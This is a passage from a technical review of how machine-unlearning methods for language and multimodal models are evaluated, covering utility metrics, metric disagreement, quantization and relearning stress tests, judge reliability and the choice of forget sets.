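- **Probability.** On the retain set, this is the length-corrected probability of the right answer, $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$. The other two sets are multiple-choice, so the score is the right answer's share of the probability given to all the options, $P(a_1\mid q)/\sum_i P(a_i\mid q)$.
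- **ROUGE-L recall.** This measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's own answer.
- **Truth ratio.** A high truth ratio $R$ means that the model finds wrong answers likely, so the score is $\max(0, 1-R)$.

If the nine numbers are $s_1,\dots,s_9$, model utility is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{model utility} = \frac{9}{\frac{1}{s_1}+\frac{1}{s_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{s_9}}.$$

Suppose eight scores are 0.7 and one is 0.1. The sum in the denominator is $8/0.7 + 1/0.1$, or 21.4, so model utility is $9/21.4$, or 0.42. The ordinary average would be 0.63. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that good scores could not hide a very poor one, and Dorna and colleagues use it to rate metrics for the same reason.

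The lowest score therefore strongly affects the result. In this example, raising the 0.1 to 0.2 would increase model utility to 0.55, while raising the other eight scores to 0.9 would increase it only to 0.48. Two methods can differ in model utility mainly because of one weak score, so the nine scores are worth reporting separately.

The harmonic mean is less sensitive to a moderate loss spread across the scores for one question set. If all nine scores start at 0.7 and the three for the retain set (the authors the model was supposed to keep) fall by half, model utility falls by only a quarter, from 0.70 to 0.53.

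The highest model utility achievable in practice is also well below 1. A truth ratio of about 0.57, typical of memorised facts, scores only 0.43 on this scale. This helps explain why even the retrained Llama-2-7B has a model utility of 0.62.

Maini and colleagues use several measures because each can miss a failure. A model may start writing poor answers while still giving the reference answer a high probability, and only ROUGE would show the change. The right answer can also become less probable but remain the most likely one, in which case ROUGE may stay high.

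### One score for forgetting and utility

Leaderboards often need a single number, so researchers also combine forgetting and utility. Suppose method A scores 0.95 for forgetting and 0.45 for utility, and method B scores 0.70 for both. Their averages are equal. If forgetting counts for 60% of the score, A scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. If utility counts for 60%, B scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. B also scores higher with equal weights and a harmonic mean, 0.70 to 0.61. The ranking depends on the formula, and the combined score doesn't show that A has lost more than half its utility.

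Such a tie occurred in *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten methods for multimodal models. Gradient difference and MIP-Editor, which was designed for such models, tied for the best overall score. Gradient difference scored higher on forgetting and MIP-Editor on retained utility, so an operator would still have to choose between them. In Yu and colleagues' tests on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, their method had the best forgetting score, but AltPO was slightly ahead once they included model utility.

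Averaging within the utility score can also hide a loss. Chew and colleagues rank methods by their average score on unseen retain questions minus their average on unseen forget questions. Gradient difference ranked first on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a multimodal model. Its six retain scores, from questions in three formats with and without images, averaged 62.6, up from 56.8 before unlearning. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images fell from 72.3% to 48.5%. Gains on the other formats, probably from training on similar questions, outweighed this loss in the average.

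The settings used for unlearning can also change which method performs best. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL minimisation seemed to do nothing, but at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ KL minimisation won by a wide margin. Most of the multimodal benchmarks they reviewed used the same settings for every method, which can favour methods that suit those settings.

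The stopping point also affects the scores. With gradient difference and "I don't know" training, model utility recovered late in the run as forget quality fell, so stopping early gives these methods higher forget quality and lower utility than stopping late. Maini and colleagues plotted both scores throughout the run, which shows this trade-off better than any combined score.

### How far the metrics agree

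*Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) tested whether five common measures rank unlearning methods in the same order. Three were forget accuracy, retain accuracy and a membership attack. The other two compared the unlearned model's activations and output probabilities with those of a retrained model. The first version of the study covered 36 models, produced by four methods on three sets of questions about images.

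The rankings often conflicted. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.26 between forget accuracy and activation distance. Gradient ascent ranked first on the membership attack and last on activation distance. On two of the question sets, the accuracies were nearly all 0 or all 1, so there was little difference to rank. On the remaining set, $\tau$ was −0.22.

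Khan and colleagues proposed resolving the conflict with a weighted score that gives more weight to measures that better predict how close a model's parameters are to the retrained model's. Retain accuracy received 65.6% of the weight, the membership attack 30.4%, and forget accuracy 1.4%. Gradient ascent ranked first, although Khan and colleagues describe the model it produced as collapsed. Deriving the weights from data can still produce a poor ranking, especially with so few models.

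A revised version of the study, retitled *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, is more cautious. It recommends that any combined score come with its components, its weights and a test of how much the ranking depends on them. It also checks the test itself before comparing methods, and found several problems:

- On MLLMU-Bench, a set of questions about invented people, the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retrained model 6.2%. There was too little knowledge to forget for the test to separate good methods from bad ones.
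- Another dataset contained several copies of each question with the options in a different order. A random split would put copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set.
- A lenient scoring rule accepted any answer that contained the correct letter. It gave one NPO model 90% instead of 67%, because the model's answers listed several letters.

Khan and colleagues then tested 234 unlearned models, using six methods at three learning rates. They measured each model's distance from the retrained one as

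$$D = |\mathrm{FA}_u - \mathrm{FA}_r| + |\mathrm{RA}_u - \mathrm{RA}_r|,$$

where FA is forget accuracy, RA is retain accuracy, and the subscripts stand for the unlearned and retrained models. The retrained models answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly, so a much lower forget accuracy overshoots the target.

With LLaVA at the lowest learning rate, ranking the methods from lowest to highest forget accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by $D$. At the highest rate, the order was completely reversed on one dataset and nearly reversed on the other. The method closest to the retrained model also changed with the learning rate.

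Retain accuracy explains much of the reversal. Among the 64 of 234 models whose retain accuracy had fallen below 70%, lower forget accuracy nearly always meant a greater distance from the retrained model, while among the other 170 it tended to mean a smaller one. Low forget accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without first checking retain accuracy.

A low $D$ does not show that a model resembles the retrained one. Of the 170 working models, 132 had a smaller $D$ than the original model, but only 11 had activations closer to the retrained model's. The study used related models, multiple-choice questions and only 100 forget questions at a time, so these proportions may not hold in other settings.

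### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate questions. A system can do well on such a test by detecting which questions concern the material it was meant to forget and declining to answer them.

One demonstration used a filter that searches each question and answer for the full name of a TOFU author in the forget set. If it finds one, it replaces the answer with a refusal. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the answers on each forget set and left every retain-set answer correct, although the underlying model had forgotten nothing.

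ECO, an unlearning method, trains a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten material and corrupts the model's input when it detects one. In the first version for WMDP, the classifier relied on an introductory phrase that the testing software added. The phrase contained the word "college" for many of the harmless questions but not for the hazardous ones. When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, the classifier was right only 37% of the time.

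Real users may ask about forgotten and retained material in one request. To test such requests, Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. One query asked for the names of a forgotten author born in Kazakhstan and a retained author born in Ghana. The retrained model invented a name for the Kazakhstan-born author and correctly named the Ghana-born author.

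The unlearned models tended to treat the whole query as either something to forget or something to retain. For one pair of questions, a model trained to say "I don't know" refused to answer both, while ECO named both authors. Over many such pairs, both methods did much worse on the retained questions than when they received those questions alone, usually because they refused the whole query. Gradient ascent answered single questions less well, but its results were similar in both settings, an advantage that a test with only separate questions would have missed.

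A single word can have the same effect. Thaker and colleagues took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text that RMU trains a model to forget. The right answer was unchanged, and the original model generally did better, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model lost 28 points and fell nearly to chance. RMU scrambles activations on hazardous text, so the term probably disrupted the model's processing of the entire question. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did even worse.

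*BLUR* (2025) builds a benchmark from these mixed queries, including a version for the Harry Potter material. It also tests further training on data that overlap with both the forget set and the retain set. Methods that had looked effective on separate questions failed on even simple combinations of them.

### Broken output that passes as forgetting

Unlearning can stop a model from revealing private facts by damaging it so badly that it can no longer write a sentence. In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) designed S-MLLMUn Bench to distinguish such damage from selective forgetting. The benchmark contains 1,000 profiles of invented people, each with a computer-generated face, private details such as a birthplace and salary, and a medical photograph of an eye.

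Researchers fine-tune a model on all the profiles and then try to remove 5%, 10% or 15% of them. The unlearning method receives the forget set and an equally large sample of the retain set. The test uses reworded questions, so a method cannot succeed just by blocking the phrasing it trained on. Some questions cover private details, and others cover what anyone could see in the picture, such as a person's hair colour. A model should still answer the second kind, even about people it has forgotten.

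Another language model grades the answers separately for factual accuracy and coherence. The coherence grade doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so a clear refusal can score well. The table shows grades out of ten for LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the 10% split. The private facts are the ones asked about with a photograph. SMFA is Zeng and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Private facts, forget set | Private facts, retain set | Image understanding | Coherence |
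|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the profiles | 1.39 | 1.46 | 7.78 | 7.98 |
| Original | 7.87 | 7.66 | 7.60 | 7.89 |
| Gradient difference | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2.11 |
| KL minimisation | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| "I don't know" training | 4.99 | 5.71 | 4.54 | 7.84 |
| SMFA | 4.93 | 6.49 | 6.60 | 7.97 |

KL minimisation has the lowest, and so best, score in the first column, with gradient difference close behind. Both score below the model that never saw the profiles, which gets some credit for guesses. But the last two columns show that both methods destroyed the model's ability to describe a picture or write a coherent answer.

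A newspaper report by Wang Min (2026), *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* ("If you delete the chat log, has the model really forgotten?"), describes such a failure. When the researchers asked one unlearned model which city a person lived in, it repeated a single word over and over, and it gave the same word when they asked about someone's hair colour.

Coherence and image understanding need separate tests because a model can lose one without the other. After "I don't know" training, the model writes as coherently as before, but its image understanding drops from 7.60 to 4.54. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, showed a larger gap after TIES-Merging, a technique for combining several fine-tuned models into one. It scored 7.81 for coherence and 0.04 for image understanding, perhaps because it refused nearly every question.

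Zeng and colleagues also compute an overall memory score by subtracting the grade for private facts in the forget set from the grade for the retain set, averaged over questions with and without images. A model unlearned with gradient difference scores −0.02, and the original model scores −0.11. The subtraction keeps a model that has lost everything from ranking highly, but such a model can score about the same as one that has forgotten nothing.

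SMFA has the best overall memory score, 1.71, and keeps most of the model's image understanding. But it scores 4.93 on forgotten facts, far above the 1.39 of the model that never saw the profiles. Zenglin Shi, who leads the research group, acknowledges in Wang's report that people can still extract some of the facts.

The average for image understanding also hides that scores on faces stayed fairly stable across methods, while scores on the eye photographs were much more likely to fall. A test with only faces would have missed this damage to a specialised skill.

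### Abilities that utility tests rarely cover

Most of these tests consist of short questions with known answers. RWKU includes a reasoning test, but TOFU's model utility and MUSE's utility score don't include one. Thaker and colleagues worked only in English, the original language of every benchmark they considered, so their results don't show whether unlearning harms a model's performance in other languages.

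Chen and colleagues' software collects seven utility measures for multimodal models, including fluency, specificity and a suite of general tests. None specifically tests long tasks or calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An overall average also doesn't show whether utility falls more for some demographic groups than for others, or how much it falls as deletion requests accumulate.

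## Whether a good score means the information is gone

A model can pass a benchmark's tests of forgetting and utility and still contain the information it was supposed to forget. Researchers check for this with stress tests, which change the questions or the model to see whether the information returns. They have also tested the metrics on models whose training data they know.

### Testing the metrics

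Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics for faithfulness, which is how well a metric separates models that know TOFU's facts from models that don't. The truth ratio did best. A faithfulness of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models with the knowledge had trained on the usual answers, paraphrases or biographies. To make the two groups hard to tell apart, they trained some of the other models on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities, so a metric that merely reacted to the style of the training data would do badly.

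For robustness, they made two kinds of change to models after unlearning. One is compression, which here means storing each weight with only 4 bits. Compression adds no facts, so the measured knowledge $m$ should not rise, and the robustness score is

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\ 1\right).$$

The other is relearning, which is further training after unlearning, in this case one pass over the forget set. Relearning teaches the facts to any model, so the score compares the unlearned model's gain with the retrained model's:

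$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the retrained model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\ 1\right).$$

Suppose both models start at 0.2, and relearning raises the retrained model to 0.4 and the unlearned one to 0.6. Then $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model picked up the facts twice as fast, so it probably still had some of them when its score on the metric indicated that they were gone. Dorna and colleagues applied these checks only to models that had kept at least 80% of their utility and counted as having forgotten under the metric being tested.

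| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership attack (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

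Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it completes the rest correctly. If the model needs to see the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks as most likely when it is given the correct tokens that come before each one.

Even extraction strength scored only 0.68 for relearning, so some models that had forgotten the facts by this metric relearned them suspiciously fast. The membership attack has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to ROUGE. It is good at distinguishing models that have the knowledge from those that don't, but compression alone often changes its result. Forget quality was not among the 12 metrics, so the good result for truth ratios doesn't carry over to the p-value that TOFU computes from them. All these results come from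 one small model, with 1 billion weights, and from facts learned in fine-tuning.

The choice of metrics can decide which method ranks first. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison of eight unlearning methods, gradient difference came last when the overall score included privacy and first when it didn't. Output tests alone may also be unreliable, since *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) probed models' internal features and found recoverable traces in models that had passed such tests.

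### A stress test of models with high forget quality

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with a high forget quality still reveal the facts they were meant to forget. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. Four change the model's weights, while the other two, SPUL and ICUL, only add material to the prompt.

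The stress tests covered the four weight-changing methods on the 1% split, which has 40 questions about two invented authors. Each question appeared in eight adversarial forms, for 320 tests per method. A language model trained on TOFU scored each reply from 0 to 1 on how much of the reference answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality, 1% | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Recovered, 1% |
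|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| Original model | – | – | – | 87.5% |

Information was recoverable in 72.8% to 75.3% of tests for the three methods with a forget quality above 0.91. RMU, the fourth method, had the lowest forget quality and the highest recovery rate. By this measure, none of the methods made the facts much harder to obtain than before unlearning.

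Recovery depended on the form of the question. It was lowest for multiple-choice questions, at 45% to 70%, and highest for RMU on one form that asked the model to complete a text, at 95%. Fairly direct requests succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so clever wording probably wasn't the main reason for the high rates. Forget quality doesn't measure what the model writes, so it and the stress test can give conflicting results even on the same question. Gupta and colleagues don't report the judge's scores for replies to the ordinary English questions. Those scores would have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the measure.

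SPUL and ICUL were left out of the stress tests because their forget quality collapses on the larger splits. Most of that collapse comes from the larger number of questions. The p-values imply that SPUL's distance $D$ from the retrained model falls from about 0.22 on the 1% split to 0.17 and then 0.14 on the larger ones, while ICUL's falls from 0.20 to about 0.12. Both methods therefore get closer to the retrained model as their scores get worse. On the 1% split, which the stress tests used, both would have passed TOFU's p-value threshold of 0.05.

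### How far to trust the judge

A threshold of 0.2 is low, and Gupta and colleagues checked it by having one of the team read ten replies without seeing the judge's scores. The annotator and the judge agreed on seven. Near the threshold, the scores did not separate wrong answers from disclosures. The four closest replies were two wrong answers at 0.189 and 0.213, a correct disclosure at 0.190, and a partial one at 0.214. Another wrong answer, which gave an author's parents the wrong professions, scored 0.739, probably because its sentence had the same structure as the reference answer. No threshold would have matched the annotator on more than eight of the ten.

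Gupta and colleagues picked the ten replies to cover all the methods and question forms, so, as they acknowledge, seven out of ten isn't an estimate of the judge's accuracy. They also report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE over all 1,280 replies. The correlation is only limited evidence that the judge is accurate, because ROUGE also gives credit for shared phrasing when the fact is wrong.

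Some of the recoveries are certainly real. After unlearning with NPO, the model reproduced word for word a 27-word answer about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, which nobody could guess. The example the paper discusses at most length is weaker evidence. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model that had never been trained on facts about him might well infer that from his name.

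### The missing result for the retrained model

Running the same tests on a model that never trained on the two authors would show how many recoveries are guesses or errors by the judge. Gupta and colleagues had such a model, because measuring forget quality requires one, but they report no stress-test result for it.

Without the retrained model's recovery rate, the only reference point is the original model's 87.5%. NPO lowered the rate by 14.7 points. That is 19% of the gap between the original and retrained models if the retrained model would score 10%, but 53% if it would score 60%.

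The floor is unlikely to be zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained only on TOFU's retain set still gave a considerable share of answers containing the target facts, including some that looked hard to guess. Zhai and colleagues' count for plain questions was lower, at 8.5%. Gupta and colleagues' floor could be well above that, because they retried unsuccessful attempts and accepted partial answers. However, guessable questions may not explain most of their recoveries. If they did, the same questions should have leaked after every method, but the correlations between methods were weak, from −0.02 to 0.29. A noisy judge would also weaken these correlations.

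*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) runs its leakage test on a retrained model as a control. The test measures whether an outsider can tell from a reply that the question concerned the forget set. On TOFU's 10% split, the retrained model scores about 0.5, the same as guessing, so the test gives no false positive on a model that never saw the forget set.

The same gap affects the study's most encouraging figure, a 2.95% leak rate on translated questions. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and counted a reply as a leak when its ROUGE score exceeded 0.3, which happened in 33 of 1,116 cases. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

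These results don't show that the information is safe in other languages. The paper gives no rate for the original model, which can produce the answers, and doesn't state whether the reference answers were in English. If they were in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would share almost no words with them. The German, Spanish and Chinese rates were also identical for all four methods, which suggests that they depend more on the questions and the measure than on the unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which unlearning in one language did not reliably carry over to others.

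### Questions that take several steps

A model may be unable to state Tom Cruise's nationality and still correctly name the continent his country is in. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts. The questions take six logical forms. In some, the model must follow a chain of facts, while in others it must eliminate alternatives or reason backwards from something that isn't true. The facts come from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books.

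They applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion weights and measured how much accuracy fell relative to the original model. Results varied widely with the form of the question. For the task vector method on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy fell by 63.5% on chained questions but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards. With attention shifting, accuracy on the backwards questions rose by 44%, which a benchmark with only direct or chained questions would not have shown.

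Qian and colleagues then took the questions that a model had stopped answering correctly and tried to recover the answers with compression, repeated sampling and a change to the prompt. Compression restored 78% to 89% of the answers lost to gradient ascent and NPO across all three models. Multi-hop questions had a higher recovery rate than direct ones in 40 of the 54 comparisons, though often by only a few percentage points.

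No method did well on forgetting, robustness and utility together. With Llama and the Wikidata facts, PALU, which changes how the model begins its answers, came closest on forgetting and robustness. It scored 93.0% for forgetting and 87.1% for robustness to recovery, but the model kept only 49.9% of its original score on a set of reasoning tasks. With RMU, the model kept 99.2% of that score, but the method removed little of the information.

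These models learned the facts in pretraining, so there was no model retrained without them to put through the same tests. This matters particularly for multi-hop questions because some have few plausible answers. A model that has lost someone's nationality, for example, will still often name the right continent, especially with several attempts. Guessing may therefore explain part of the higher recovery rates, but it can't easily explain why compression alone restores most of the lost answers to direct questions.

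### Lower numerical precision

The strongest evidence about compression comes from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer possible values so that the model takes less memory. Companies do this routinely, so forgotten information could return without anyone trying to recover it.

Zhang and colleagues ran unlearning methods on MUSE and tested the models before and after rounding their weights to lower precision. Methods that try to protect utility left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. The table shows verbatim memorisation of the Harry Potter novels.

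| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + retain-set training | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty for drifting from the original | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain-set training | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO + penalty for drifting from the original | 12.4 | 70.9 |

The second row is the control that Gupta and colleagues' study lacks. Rounding hardly changes the retrained model's score, so rounding itself doesn't supply the text of the novels. The passages that reappear in the other models must have been in their weights before rounding.

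Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning changes the weights very little. With $N$ bits, the gap between neighbouring rounded values is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 10 to 12. At 4 bits both values round to 0, so the change disappears, while at 8 bits they round to 9.4 and 12.5. When this happens to most weights, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original.

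The result therefore also depends on the settings. When Zhang and colleagues used larger updates on selected parts of the network, NPO with retain-set training scored 0 for verbatim memorisation both before and after rounding, but its utility score at full precision fell from 57.0 to 46.1. Gradient ascent on its own also stayed at 0 after rounding, because it had left the model unable to answer anything.

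### Relearning and repeated sampling

A little further training often brings back much of what a model appeared to have forgotten, even when the new training text doesn't contain it. *BLUR* found this for every dataset and unlearning method it tested. Text barely related to the forgotten subject raised the scores somewhat, and closely related text raised them more. Sentence structure may matter more than topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with a similar sentence structure restored much more than text on the same topic, and three ways of detecting the forgotten content agreed almost perfectly. This may mean the methods had partly suppressed a way of phrasing answers.

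How well unlearning survives further training depends on what the model is trained on. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods on WMDP and found that resistance to relearning on the forgotten subject differed substantially from resistance to fine-tuning on other subjects.

Most benchmarks score one answer per question, usually the model's most likely one. Deployed language models often choose randomly among likely words, so the same question can get different answers. *Leak@k* (2025) drew up to 128 answers to each question and found that leakage grew with the number of answers and with the randomness. On WMDP, a model unlearned with RMU revealed almost nothing at low randomness and clearly more at high randomness.

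Tests that sample many answers are realistic, because even one disclosure in a hundred answers may be too many for a private person. They need a control even more than single-answer tests do. A model that picks among four options at random has a probability of $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%, of picking the right one at least once in ten attempts. Measured leakage therefore grows with the number of attempts even if the model knows nothing, and the test should measure how far this growth exceeds that of a model that never learned the material.

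### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that stress tests can put information into a model and then count it as recovered. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy then rose significantly on held-out questions about facts it had never seen. The training evidently taught it patterns that run through the whole dataset. Relearning on TOFU's retain set could therefore raise scores on the forget set even if unlearning had worked perfectly.

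Image classifiers show the same effect. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied a relearning method to networks retrained without one of ten classes. Their accuracy on the missing class rose from zero to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class. So an unlearned network that reaches 40% after such relearning may have retained no information about the class.

Feng and colleagues extend the argument to prompts. In an earlier experiment by Łucki and colleagues, an automatically optimised prompt of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 55%. Specifying the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes

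$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits},$$

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold $100 \times \log_2 32000$, or about 1,500 bits. The prompt would in principle have room for all the answers.

This part of the argument is less convincing, because Łucki and colleagues optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the prompt could contain the answers to the rest. To support the argument, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small Llama model to the biology questions and optimised a prompt on that model. When they used the prompt with the ordinary version, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. But the ordinary version had not been through unlearning, so the prompt may simply have helped it use information it already contained.

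They have stronger evidence that the results depend on the format of the answers. With one optimised prompt, accuracy on the biology questions was 53.9% when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Relearning also restored the original accuracy when the model chose a letter, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO. In a third test, which looks for the shortest prompt that produces a given answer, NPO looked better or worse than no unlearning depending on the format.

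Feng and colleagues propose that a stress test should add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will actually use the model. They ask researchers to state how much information a test could supply and to report leakage separately for each answer format. They also recommend tests for memorisation, but caution that only a positive result is informative.

Their criticism doesn't apply equally to all the evidence. Rounding the weights adds no facts about the forget set, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with the retrained model. Łucki and colleagues' relearning experiment is also hard to explain away, because its few training examples couldn't have taught the model as much biology as it regained. After RMU, a Zephyr-7B model answered 29.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Training on five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4%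 it had scored before unlearning.

### Separating recovery from new learning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test that avoids teaching the model the answers it is tested on. They have a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the others. If accuracy on the held-out fifth returns, information about those facts was still in the weights.

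Their standard for removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the original model's weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, then the information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

$I$ is mutual information, which is zero when the weights contain no information about which answer was true. Accuracy on the untouched facts is a rough estimate of $I$.

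Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each fifth of the questions they held out from retraining had 157 questions. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that largely preserved the model's other abilities.

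They also fine-tuned a model on random birth years for made-up people. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Because the birth years were invented, they could run the same retraining on a control model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on the untouched fifth was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the retraining itself supplied almost no information about those birth years.

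The control also helps interpret the recovery rate, which doesn't fall to zero when the information is gone. If the original model answered 90% of the birth-year questions correctly, a model that knew none of the answers would still have a recovery rate of about 35%. So gradient difference and training on wrong answers may have removed the birth years almost completely.

This is a reason to doubt that success on TOFU or MUSE carries over to what a model learned in pretraining, although Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset and draw this conclusion cautiously. Their evidence on pretrained facts is also limited, because no comparable model without those facts was available. The claim that retraining didn't teach the model the facts it was then tested on therefore depends on how independent the test questions were of the retraining questions.

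They also checked that the test can find information known to be present. They trained only the earlier half of a model's layers on the birth years, then ran the unlearning on only the later half, so the facts stayed in the model. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35%, and the retraining test brought it back to 83%. But a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might then leave the others hidden. A low recovery rate is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the information was removed.

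## How the data to be forgotten are chosen

Every test of an unlearning method needs a forget set, and in most benchmarks the researchers choose it in advance. Cianfarani and Cohen note that image classification studies usually use randomly drawn images or a whole class. TOFU and MUSE supply ready-made lists. Real requests come one after another from people with their own reasons, who often can't name the documents that the model learned from.

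### Forget sets chosen to be difficult

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched for the forget set on which unlearning fails most clearly. Their search alternates between two steps. One step unlearns a candidate forget set. The other measures the unlearned model's loss on that set and changes the selection to make the loss lower, which favours examples the model still gets right after unlearning. If $w_i$ is 1 when example $z_i$ is in the forget set and 0 when it isn't, the search looks for

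$$\min_{w} \sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(\theta_u(w), z_i\big),$$

where $\theta_u(w)$ stands for the weights after unlearning the selected examples and $\ell$ is the loss. The size of the forget set is fixed, and a small extra term keeps the search stable.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the training data in the forget set. The average gap here also includes a simple membership attack. The last three methods train the model on changed labels for the forget set.

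| Method | Average gap, random set | Average gap, chosen set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| SCRUB | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Random labels | 4.4 | 24.9 |
| SalUn | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| Boundary shrinking | 6.8 | 37.2 |

SalUn came closer to retraining than the other eight approximate methods on random sets, but was more than 24 points away from it on the chosen set. The membership attack classified 96% of the chosen pictures as unseen after SalUn, but none of them after retraining.

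Fan and colleagues call the chosen set the worst case, which is a confusing name. Models retrained without it still labelled every picture in it correctly, compared with 94.7% for a random set, so the original model hardly needs to change. Methods that change the model little therefore do well, and methods that train it on wrong labels do badly.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), define difficulty by distance from the retrained model, and come to nearly the opposite view of such pictures. They rank examples by a memorisation score:

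$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

For a typical aeroplane, the two probabilities might be 1.00 and 0.99, which gives a score of 0.01. For a mislabelled picture they might be 0.95 and 0.05, because a model can learn the wrong label only from that picture.

Zhao and colleagues built forget sets from the 3,000 least memorised pictures, the 3,000 with memorisation scores nearest 0.5, and the 3,000 most memorised. Most methods ended up further from the retrained model as memorisation rose. On the least memorised pictures, the original model did well without any unlearning, while SalUn and random labels did poorly. On the most memorised pictures in CIFAR-10, SalUn did best.

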